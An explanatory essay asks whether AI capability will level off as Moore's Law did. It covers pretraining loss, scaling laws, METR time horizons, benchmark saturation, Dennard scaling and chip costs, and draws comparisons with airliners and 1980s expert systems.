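# Will AI progress level off as Moore's Law did, and what would a stall mean for experts?

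## What it would mean for AI progress to level off

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Their capability, measured by the tasks they complete successfully, has risen quickly for several years. In a plateau, the rate of improvement would fall to near zero and stay there. A slowdown would mean that capability kept rising, but less quickly. People who expect a plateau often cite Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which slowed after several decades. More than one thing is growing in AI, and judging the comparison requires knowing what those things are.

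### How developers build a model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. At every position in the text, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the values slightly so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

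Developers follow the progress of pretraining with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that probability was 0.5, the token counts for −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A probability of 0.01 would count for 4.6, and a probability of 1 for nothing. The loss is the average over all N tokens of a test text:

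loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower loss is better. A loss can be converted back into a probability by raising e to the power of minus the loss. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the right next token a probability of about 0.40 on average (using the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 0.47. This difference of 0.15 compounds with each token, so the better model gives a 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher.

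Pretraining loss is a limited measure. It depends on the text chosen for the test. OpenAI's published figures cover 13 models tested on text held back from the company's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, so *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns against comparing one company's models with another's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss covers only the raw pretrained model. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant.

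In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Suppose a model writes sixteen versions of a small program and three of them pass the tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to those three. Reinforcement learning favours whatever works, including methods that nobody wrote down, whereas pretraining favours whatever resembles text that people wrote. Scoring is easiest on checkable tasks, those whose results a computer can test quickly and reliably, such as writing a formal proof or a program with tests. It is harder for tasks such as choosing a new direction for research, where success is ill-defined or slow to show.

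Thinking time is the computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The model writes out intermediate steps, often at length, and can start again when it finds an error. A developer pays for training compute once, but thinking time adds to the cost of every question. More thinking time makes answers more accurate but slower. The interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* describes this trade-off between two versions of the model GPT-5.5, one of which uses more computation per answer. The research group Epoch AI notes that more computation at answer time, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to attribute the gains that followed to any one of them.

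These stages can advance at different rates. Mowshowitz observes that, on OpenAI's figures, the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reinforcement learning, other later-stage training and the shift to reasoning models. Someone tracking only the loss would have seen a plateau in years when the models became far more useful.

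### Three different things people call a plateau

The simplest way for AI progress to stop is for its inputs to stop growing, which can happen without any failure in the technology. Developers need chips, electricity, text, researchers and money. If next year's model gets no more of these than this year's, any improvement will have to come from using them better.

With diminishing returns, by contrast, the inputs keep growing but each additional unit yields a smaller improvement. Researchers describe this relation with a scaling law, a fitted formula that links loss to training compute, model size and amount of data. ElFadeel (2024) uses the simplified figure of a 20% lower loss for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a loss of 1.00 falls to 0.80 with ten times the compute, 0.64 with a hundred times and 0.51 with a thousand times. The law holds throughout, yet each improvement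 is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute. Applied naively to the error rate on a test, the same rule would take a model from 80% correct to 84%. People who say that scaling laws "have stopped working" may only be seeing the smaller gains that the laws predict.

The third meaning is a ceiling, a level of capability that this kind of system cannot pass however much anyone spends on it. People disagree about whether language models have one. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that they will plateau, arguing that human thinking comes in two classes of complexity and that language models are good at only one. Carlini once found this sort of argument convincing but no longer does. Physical laws explain why no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the moon, Carlini writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, but nobody has found such a law for language models. That is a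 fair reply to anyone who claims to know where the ceiling is, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More investment can fix a shortage of inputs for as long as investors are willing to provide it. It can also offset diminishing returns for a while, but each step costs more than the last, so diminishing returns tend to end in a shortage of inputs. Only a new method would help against a true ceiling.

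### Why the early data cannot settle it

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period. An S-curve starts out in almost the same way, but after an inflection point each period adds less than the one before, and the curve flattens towards a ceiling. The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period. One keeps doubling forever, while the other has a ceiling of 1,000.

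| Period | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve as share of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 99% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 49% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 20% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6% |

Up to period 6, the two curves differ by less than the error in most measurements of AI. The S-curve reaches its inflection point just before period 10, at half the ceiling. Progress would feel fastest there, just as it began to slow. The S-curve adds about 300 between periods 8 and 10, more than in any earlier two-period span.

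To look for such a bend, one needs a measure that can rise without limit. The percentage of correct answers on a test will not do, since it stops at 100 and will always flatten in the end. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, therefore uses the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how it works. METR assembled 228 software tasks and timed professional engineers on them, typically with about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks usable timings were lacking, and an expert's estimate filled the gap. Each model then attempted the same tasks several times, and METR fitted a curve for the probability of success p on a task of length t:

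ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. It doesn't depend on how long the model takes. GPT-4's time horizon is 4 minutes.

A time horizon in minutes is easy to understand, but equal gains in it are not always equally difficult. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so a model gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The main alternative is a capability index, a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. An index draws on far more evidence than one set of tasks, but its points have no meaning outside the scale.

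In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's own data to compare METR's exponential with a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. The two projections stayed close until about July 2026, after which the exponential kept climbing and the other flattened. They acknowledge that data alone cannot in general rule out either model. They also prove that the product of several S-curves can keep rising steeply while older components flatten, as long as some component has not yet reached its inflection point. A long exponential may therefore be made up of successive techniques that each level off, and it lasts only while someone keeps finding the next one.

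### When a flat score means an easy test

Reports of a plateau often rest on a benchmark whose scores have stopped rising. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the noise expected in that gap. If the best model gets 96% of 10,000 questions right and the fifth-best gets 95%, their deliberately cautious formula gives noise of about 2.9 percentage points, nearly three times the gap. The saturation index is then 0.89, on a scale where 1 means that the models cannot be told apart. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 scored 0.7 or higher on this index.

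A saturated test is like a school exam on which the whole class gets full marks. The pupils may keep learning, but their marks can't rise. Sometimes scores level off because the models have mastered the task. Sometimes the test is faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, many of the tasks that models failed most often had tests that rejected correct solutions. And sometimes the top models cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. This is the most important pattern for anyone looking for a plateau, although Akhtar and colleagues note that new kinds of model, such as those trained to reason, can raise scores again.

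The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but measuring it requires hard tasks, which are in limited supply. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that the model could not complete. For that reason, Cotra, who works at METR, declined to take the figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

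### Simulation and judgment

A model could also level off in one kind of work and keep improving in another. For experts, the most important distinction is between probabilistic simulation and judgment. Probabilistic simulation means producing what an expert would be likely to write or do, by sampling from patterns learned from experts' records. Judgment means deciding what matters, what to do and whether to trust a result when there is no quick way to test the answer. A model that simulates a tax lawyer can produce a letter with the right form, citations and tone, but it would need judgment to notice that the client has asked the wrong question.

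The two are easy to confuse from outside. In *The Impossible Backhand*, Dubach describes being entirely convinced by an AI-generated video of a tennis match until a colleague who had played competitively as a junior remarked that nobody hits a backhand that way. Dubach suspects the gap may be structural and will not close with the next release.

Others expect simulation to grow into judgment. To predict an expert's next sentence accurately, a model has to track what the expert was responding to, and at some level of accuracy the difference between imitating the reasoning and doing it may disappear. Reinforcement learning also lets a model go beyond imitating what experts have done. Sceptics can answer that it does so mainly on checkable tasks, whereas judgment is needed where answers can't be checked. Much therefore depends on whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to other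 tasks. That is the central question in MIT Technology Review's account of METR's new results, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the new tasks asked models to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. The staff judged none of the designs useful, while gains in coding continued. These results cover the models of late 2026, so they don't settle what later models will be able to do.

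The first question is whether language models will stop becoming more capable, and what we can learn about that from the history of Moore's Law and other technologies. The second is what would happen to expert work, the training of new experts and investment in AI if models stalled at a point where they imitated experts well but lacked general judgment. Because the second question is conditional, we can answer it without settling the first.

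## How Moore's Law slowed, and what other stalled technologies show

### What Moore predicted

Moore's Law began as a claim about cost. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made it in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), an article for the magazine *Electronics*. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. Beyond a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore tracked the number at which a component was cheapest, which was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would give 65,000 components by 1975. In a 2005 interview that Intel reprinted with the *Electronics* article, Moore called this a blind extrapolation from a few early points. The prediction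 was nearly right, with nine doublings instead of ten.

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel and had enough data to take the trend apart. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three factors:

20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverer design) ≈ 65,000

Cleverer design, which gave less of the chip's surface to wiring and insulation and more to components, had contributed more than any other factor to the growth in components per chip. But the densest memory chips now had little space left to save, and Moore thought design could add at most another factor of four. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, and those two factors had supplied about nine of the sixteen doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which became the usual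 form of the law.

Moore's Law first slowed after only ten years, and Moore predicted this by working out which source of growth was nearly used up. That source's S-curve flattened, while the product of all the sources' S-curves kept rising, but more slowly, as in Ge and colleagues' model of AI progress.

### Four trends under one name

People use "Moore's Law" loosely for four trends: more transistors in a given area, faster clocks, less energy per operation and cheaper transistors. For decades, shrinking the transistor improved all four at once, but they then slowed at different times. The dates below come from Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*.

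| Quantity | Earlier trend | Slowed from | Later trend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | Doubled every 3 years, then every 2 from the mid-1990s | 2014 | Still rising, but off the two-year cycle | Flamm |
| Clock speed | Rose with each generation | 2004 | Flat | Constantin |
| Operations per unit of energy | Doubled every 1.6 years | About 2000 | Doubled every 2.6 years | Koomey |
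| Cost per transistor | Fell 20–30% a year | 2011 | Flat, then rising | Flamm, Constantin |

Only clock speed and cost per transistor plateaued. Energy efficiency kept improving, but much more slowly. Its doubling time rose from 1.6 years to 2.6 years, which reduces the gain over a decade from 76-fold to 14-fold.

The stall in cost is the most important of the four for Moore's original claim. Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, explains the earlier fall with a simple identity:

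cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of area × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing equipment made the smallest features 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Processing a square centimetre of silicon cost more with each generation, but manufacturers periodically brought the cost back down by moving to larger wafers, the discs from which they cut chips. With the processing cost roughly constant, a new generation every three years cut the cost of a transistor by 21% a year, and one every two years cut it by almost 30%. The last move to larger wafers came around 2002. The industry expected another at the generation called 22 nanometres (nm), but it had not happened by 2020.

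The cost per transistor stopped falling at about the same point. Or-Bach, whose company develops stacked chips and so has an interest in the matter, argued in 2014 that it had stopped at the 28 nm generation. Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates mass production at 28 nm to 2012, a year later than Constantin's date for the stall. More recently, costs have gone up. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's N5 process and will cost about $11 on A16, three generations later. The estimate comes from the analyst's own cost model, and Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than of the exact figures.

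### Why clocks stopped getting faster

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Its rise depended on a set of rules that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974, now known as Dennard scaling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives the reason for its importance. Every transistor produces heat, so a chip with ever more of them would eventually melt unless each one produced less. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly:

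power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance measures how much electric charge it takes to switch the transistor at a given voltage, and it shrinks with the transistor. A smaller transistor also switches faster, so the frequency can go up. The table shows the effect of one generation of shrinking by a factor of 0.7, first with the voltage falling by the same factor and then with the voltage fixed.

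| Multiplied by | Voltage also falls by 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Voltage² | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 2.04 |

As long as the voltage fell, manufacturers could fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 43% faster without producing more heat. With a fixed voltage, the same step doubles the heat per square millimetre, so five generations would multiply it by more than thirty.

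The supply voltage stopped falling because lowering it further would have made transistors leak too much current, a problem Horowitz, Alon and colleagues described in 2005 in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. A transistor turns on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold, and the supply voltage has to stay well above that threshold for the transistor to switch quickly. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed therefore means lowering the threshold too. But a little current leaks through even below the threshold, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross, and lowering the threshold increases this leakage exponentially. In one of the paper's examples, a change of about 160 millivolts alters the leakage a hundredfold. Making transistors smaller doesn't help, because the size of this effect depends on temperature.

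Horowitz and colleagues report that from the mid-1990s the supply voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres to 1.3 volts at 0.13 micrometres (130 nm), the generation of about 2002. At the same rate, a 14 nm chip would run on 0.14 volts, which is less than the threshold voltage. From 130 nm onwards, the voltage fell slowly if at all. Designers had also used up their margin for extra heat. They had roughly doubled the frequency in each generation, although Dennard's rules allowed an increase of only about 40%, and the heat per unit of area had risen thirtyfold even while voltages were falling.

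Dennard's 1974 paper noted that not all of a transistor's voltages could keep shrinking. Engineers therefore knew about the limit and its cause about thirty years before it stopped clock speeds from rising.

### How useful computing kept growing

When designers could no longer run one processor faster, they put several on a chip. Halving a processor's frequency allows a lower voltage. If the voltage can drop by 20%, each half-speed processor uses 0.5 × 0.8², or 0.32, of the original power, so two of them can do the work of one full-speed processor for 64% of the power. This works only if the job can be divided between processors. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors will make it more than ten times faster.

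Specialised chips save more power because they leave out the circuits that let a general-purpose processor run any program. Horowitz and colleagues found that redesigning a task to need less computation could cut power by orders of magnitude, more than any other method. They expected chips to pair a conventional processor with an array of parallel ones, and the graphics chip became the most important such array.

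Neural networks, which include today's language models, suited these chips well. Training one is mostly a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers, work that divides easily into many small jobs. MacKenzie (2026) describes in *AI's Scale* how researchers began to see this around 2010. In 2012 the network AlexNet, running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate 40% below that of its best conventional rival. The rapid growth of AI began about eight years after clock speeds had stopped rising. Since then, according to an Epoch AI estimate that MacKenzie cites, the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, far faster than Moore's Law even at its peak. Most of that growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

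People running ordinary programs did notice the slowdown. Flamm found that processors' performance on standard software improved much more slowly after 2000 than in the late 1990s, and that quality-adjusted prices also fell more slowly. Progress continued mainly where the work could be divided and someone would pay for more hardware.

### More researchers for each doubling

Even the steady years of Moore's Law took growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as a product:

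growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

The density of chips kept doubling at a fairly steady pace, which hid an exponential rise in the research effort behind it. Each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By this measure, research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level over some four decades, so it halved roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in many other industries and products.

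In *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, Equitable Growth objects to the choice of baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first did. Equitable Growth questions why anyone should be surprised that this takes 25 times as many researchers. Measured by density added, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive.

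Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on what a doubling is worth. Ideas got harder to find if each doubling of density brings the same benefit, but much easier if the benefit grows with the number of transistors added. The same uncertainty affects AI, where nobody knows whether doubling the time horizon from four minutes is worth as much as doubling it from four hours. For predicting a stall, though, the resources needed for the next step matter more than how one describes the last. When each step needs more people and money than the one before, progress slows once the budget stops growing, even if no one has reached a technical limit.

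Better computers also led to better engineering tools, which led to better computers. Carlini gives Moore's Law as the best recent example of a technology that enables its own improvement, and Flamm describes the same loop. The loop ran for half a century, but research costs kept rising. People who expect AI to speed up AI research can reply that computers only helped engineers with calculations and design, whereas an AI system might do the engineers' own work. Still, the history of chips shows that a feedback loop is not enough unless it grows faster than the problems do.

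### Belief as a cause of progress

The researchers and the money came partly because everyone in the industry expected the next doubling. Making a new generation of chips takes new light sources, materials, factory equipment and design software, all from different firms. A firm that develops its part too early has no buyers, and one that is late loses its customers. A shared forecast gave them all a date to aim for. In the 2005 interview, Moore said the law had begun as a measure of past progress and become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than it predicted.

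According to Flamm, American firms wrote the forecast into a joint roadmap in the early 1990s to speed up progress, and the roadmap later became international. New generations of chip technology then arrived every two years instead of three, which is good evidence that coordination can change the pace of a technology. The organisation behind the roadmap released its last, incomplete version in 2012, and the two-year cycle ended in 2014. Losing this coordination may have contributed to the slowdown, but firms may equally have left because they could already see the schedule becoming unaffordable.

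MacKenzie, a sociologist, finds a similar conviction in AI. Neural networks performed poorly for decades, and their supporters eventually concluded that the networks had been too small. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described an almost religious belief within the company that the networks would keep improving with scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements that supported this belief, and investors then paid for far larger models. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimate that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. MacKenzie stresses that the scaling laws behind this spending are generalisations from experience and may break down.

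Belief in a trend can lead companies to fund the search for a solution, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one. The whole chip industry wanted faster clocks, but the voltage limit stopped clock speeds from rising. Depending on belief also makes a trend fragile in a way that outsiders may miss. If enough companies doubt that the next step is worth taking, they stop paying for it, and their doubt also becomes self-fulfilling.

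### Airliners and expert systems

Passenger aircraft show how economics can stop progress well short of a physical limit. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at a little over 80% of the speed of sound. Today's Boeing 787 cruises at about 85%. Someone who had watched airliners go from propellers to jets might have predicted supersonic travel for everyone. Engineers did build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003.

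Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, however, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Its sonic boom also kept it off most routes over land, and only two airlines bought it. Most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to a short flight, so manufacturers worked on fuel use, range and safety instead of speed, and all three kept improving.

The opposite has so far happened with leading-edge chips. Bajarin argues that the rising cost per transistor would once have forced a long pause, but that AI companies now earn enough from each chip to accept the higher cost. Whether they continue to accept it depends on how much their own customers will pay for a more capable model. If most customers were content with the models they had, developers could compete on price, like the aircraft makers. Capability might then level off while AI became much cheaper and more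 widely used.

Carlini makes a similar point about crewed spaceflight. NASA's share of the US federal budget rose about fortyfold in its first seven years, and astronauts landed on the moon in 1969. The share then fell by half within five years and never recovered, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. Anyone in the mid-1960s who extrapolated from NASA's achievements would have been misled, because those achievements depended on a budget that could not keep growing so fast.

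Expert systems, the commercial success of AI in the 1980s, stalled for a different reason. These programs applied rules that engineers had obtained by interviewing experts. MYCIN, a medical system from Stanford, had several hundred rules. One was, roughly, that if a blood infection had certain features and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was fair evidence that they were *Bacteroides*. XCON, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, checked customers' orders and worked out which parts each computer needed, which saved the company millions of dollars a year.

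Getting rules from experts was slow, because they could solve a case but often could not explain how, and they remembered exceptions only when one came up. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Maintenance was just as hard, because XCON grew to thousands of rules and each new product meant changing some without breaking others. The programs also failed abruptly outside their field, since they had no general knowledge. Faster computers did little to help, because the shortage was of expertise in a form a machine could use. Carlini writes that expert systems "went nowhere", which is too harsh on XCON but right about the larger hope of reaching general intelligence by adding rules.

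Expert systems are the closest of these cases to a stall in which AI imitates experts but lacks their judgment. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text instead of interviews, and they have the broad general knowledge that expert systems lacked. But what experts can't put into words is often missing from the experts' writing too. Reinforcement learning offers a way around this for tasks whose results can be checked, but something like Feigenbaum's bottleneck may remain for other tasks.

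### How far the comparison with AI holds

Moore's Law describes transistors, an input that is useful only for the computing it makes possible, and useful computing continued to grow after several of the original trends had flattened. AI capability is an output of combining chips, text, training methods and research, so a limit on one input need not limit capability if developers can use more of another. An output can also level off while an input improves, as happened when airliner speed stayed flat despite better engines.

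Constantin's calculation tests this difference. When GPT-4 was the newest model, Constantin noted that the speed at which chips could fetch data from memory had risen only thirtyfold in twenty years. If that speed were the main constraint and developers let the time spent on memory no more than double, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and a successor to GPT-4 might not arrive until 2040. Constantin presented this as one scenario and listed ways around the problem, including stacked memory and FlashAttention, a method that accesses memory less often and tripled the training speed of one small model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The limit was real, but developers found ways around it and also got much of their progress from reinforcement learning and thinking time, which the calculation left out.

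The limits also differ in kind. Chip engineers know that transistors are made of atoms and that heat makes small switches unreliable, and they can calculate roughly where these facts begin to matter. Even so, Moore recalled that the industry had passed three or four barriers that looked formidable, and said he could never see more than three generations, or six to eight years, ahead. Carlini pointed out that AI researchers know of no comparable physical law for language models. Human brains show that matter can produce expert judgment on about 20 watts, but they don't show that language models built with today's methods will get there. Without such a law, AI might also hit a real ceiling without the thirty-year warning that Dennard gave for chips.

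We can therefore learn little about when AI might slow from the dates and shape of Moore's Law, but more from its economics. Progress came from several sources that ran out at different times. Each step took more effort than the last, and progress continued only where someone was willing to pay for it. Training compute is the closest counterpart in AI to the number of transistors on a chip, so the comparison is strongest on the question of how much AI will improve with each further increase in compute.

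## Why each gain from pretraining costs more, and what the record shows

The scaling law that links pretraining loss to training compute can be written as a short formula:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−α)

The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, an author might write either "big" or "large" in the same sentence. If one token in ten were an even choice between two words and the context determined all the others, the floor would be 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069.

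The rest, a × compute^(−α), is the reducible part, which better models can lower. The constant a depends on the data and the training method. A more efficient method lowers a, so the same compute gives a lower loss. The exponent α determines how quickly extra compute shrinks the reducible part. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible part takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The table compares this with an exponent of 0.15.

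| Compute | Reducible part left if α = 0.05 | Reducible part left if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 100 times | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 13% |

Writing on the website Econlib in November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner gave an intuitive reason for diminishing returns. Someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks already knows a lot of economics, and he doubted that reading a hundred more would even double that knowledge. A model similarly learns grammar and common facts early because they turn up on every page, but it needs far more text to learn each rarer pattern.

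### The laws of 2020 and 2022

OpenAI researchers published the first well-known scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that loss fell as a power of compute, model size and the amount of data, with exponents of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.095 respectively. Their formula had no minimum loss, which implied that all of the loss was reducible. In their experiments, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute.

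They also concluded that developers should put most of any extra compute into larger models and only a little into more text. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind corrected this in 2022, after training more than 400 models. Its researchers found that model size and text should grow in proportion, with roughly 20 tokens of text for each adjustable value. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable values. DeepMind's earlier Gopher was four times as large and used about the same compute, but Chinchilla outperformed it because it had learned from more than four times as much text.

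DeepMind's law does include a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values and D is the number of tokens. If a developer splits compute between them optimally, the reducible part of the loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.15. This exponent is much larger than 0.05, but it applies only to the loss above the floor. If the floor makes up half of a model's loss, cutting the reducible part by 30% lowers the total by 15%.

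Both laws are now out of date. Developers have changed their data and methods many times since, and they keep their current fits private. They still use the technique, though, training a series of small models, fitting the curve and extrapolating to the large one. Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

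Outside estimates suggest that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each step would have cut the reducible loss by 47% if the scaling exponent were 0.15, but by only 19% if it were 0.05. Users still found each generation strikingly better than the last. Whether this counts as good scaling depends mostly on how useful a given fall in loss is.

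### The argument that reliability is unaffordable

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that exponents this small prevent language models from reaching the reliability that science requires. Both specialise in computer simulation, where researchers know how fast the error falls as they add computation, and they judge language models by that standard. They use an exponent of 0.1 for these models, which they call generous.

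| Method | Exponent | Resources needed to halve the error | Resources needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving an equation on a one-dimensional grid | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Random sampling (Monte Carlo) | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, generous figure | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Language model, compute exponent of 2020 | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

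Coveney and Succi argue that language models scale well given the difficulty of their problem. Grid methods get rapidly worse as the number of variables grows, and with more than 20 variables the usual kind would do worse than an exponent of 0.1. A passage of text has hundreds or thousands of variables. Even so, accurate answers from language models would still take more resources than are available. They also suspect a deeper cause, that the mechanism that lets these networks learn complicated patterns also produces many extreme outputs, so errors accumulate. Larger data sets also contain more chance correlations, whatever the data are about.

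Coveney and Succi's example from 2025 is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly by scaling up pretraining. Developers paid 15 to 30 times as much to use it as they did for GPT-4o. It wrote better, but Coveney and Succi found no substantial gain in mathematics or science.

Coveney and Succi's argument is weakest where it moves from loss to reliability. A model that splits its probability between "big" and "large" adds to its loss, even when either word would be correct. They also warn that loss isn't the same as error, and that pushing it too low can make the results worse. We therefore can't use the exponent for loss to work out how fast the error rate falls. With the 2022 exponent, a tenfold cut in the reducible part of the loss would take about 5 million times the compute, instead of 10²⁰ times. That is still unaffordable, so they are right that nobody will get near-perfect prediction by scale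 alone.

Scientists may not need a reliable model, however. If a computer can check a proof, a model that fails nine times out of ten has a 99% chance of finding a correct proof within 44 independent attempts. The reliability then comes from the checker, so the argument is strongest for work that can't be checked this way, such as interpreting an ambiguous experiment.

In a comment on Sumner's Econlib post, the writer gwern replied that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured this in detail and used the power laws to design their models. Gwern said that only a loss higher than the law predicted would be news.

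In 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Gwern suggested that the training run might have gone wrong, or that a shortage of data centres might have kept Orion from getting the hundredfold increase in compute that earlier generations had received. Orion might also have predicted text as well as expected but been no better at useful tasks. Only some of these explanations would be bad signs for later models, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell at the time which was true.

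### How small gains can lengthen tasks

A fall in loss may also be worth more than it looks when a task has many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent of each other, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. It drops to one half at:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed at even odds |
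|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that a model whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9% would appear to plateau on a test of single steps, but could complete tasks ten times as long.

Task length is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so tasks ten times as long require a tenfold lower error rate. If errors per step fell only as fast as the loss does with an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by just 12%. Compounding is therefore a good reply to someone who sees a plateau in scores close to 100%, but it answers Coveney and Succi only if errors on real steps fall much faster than the loss.

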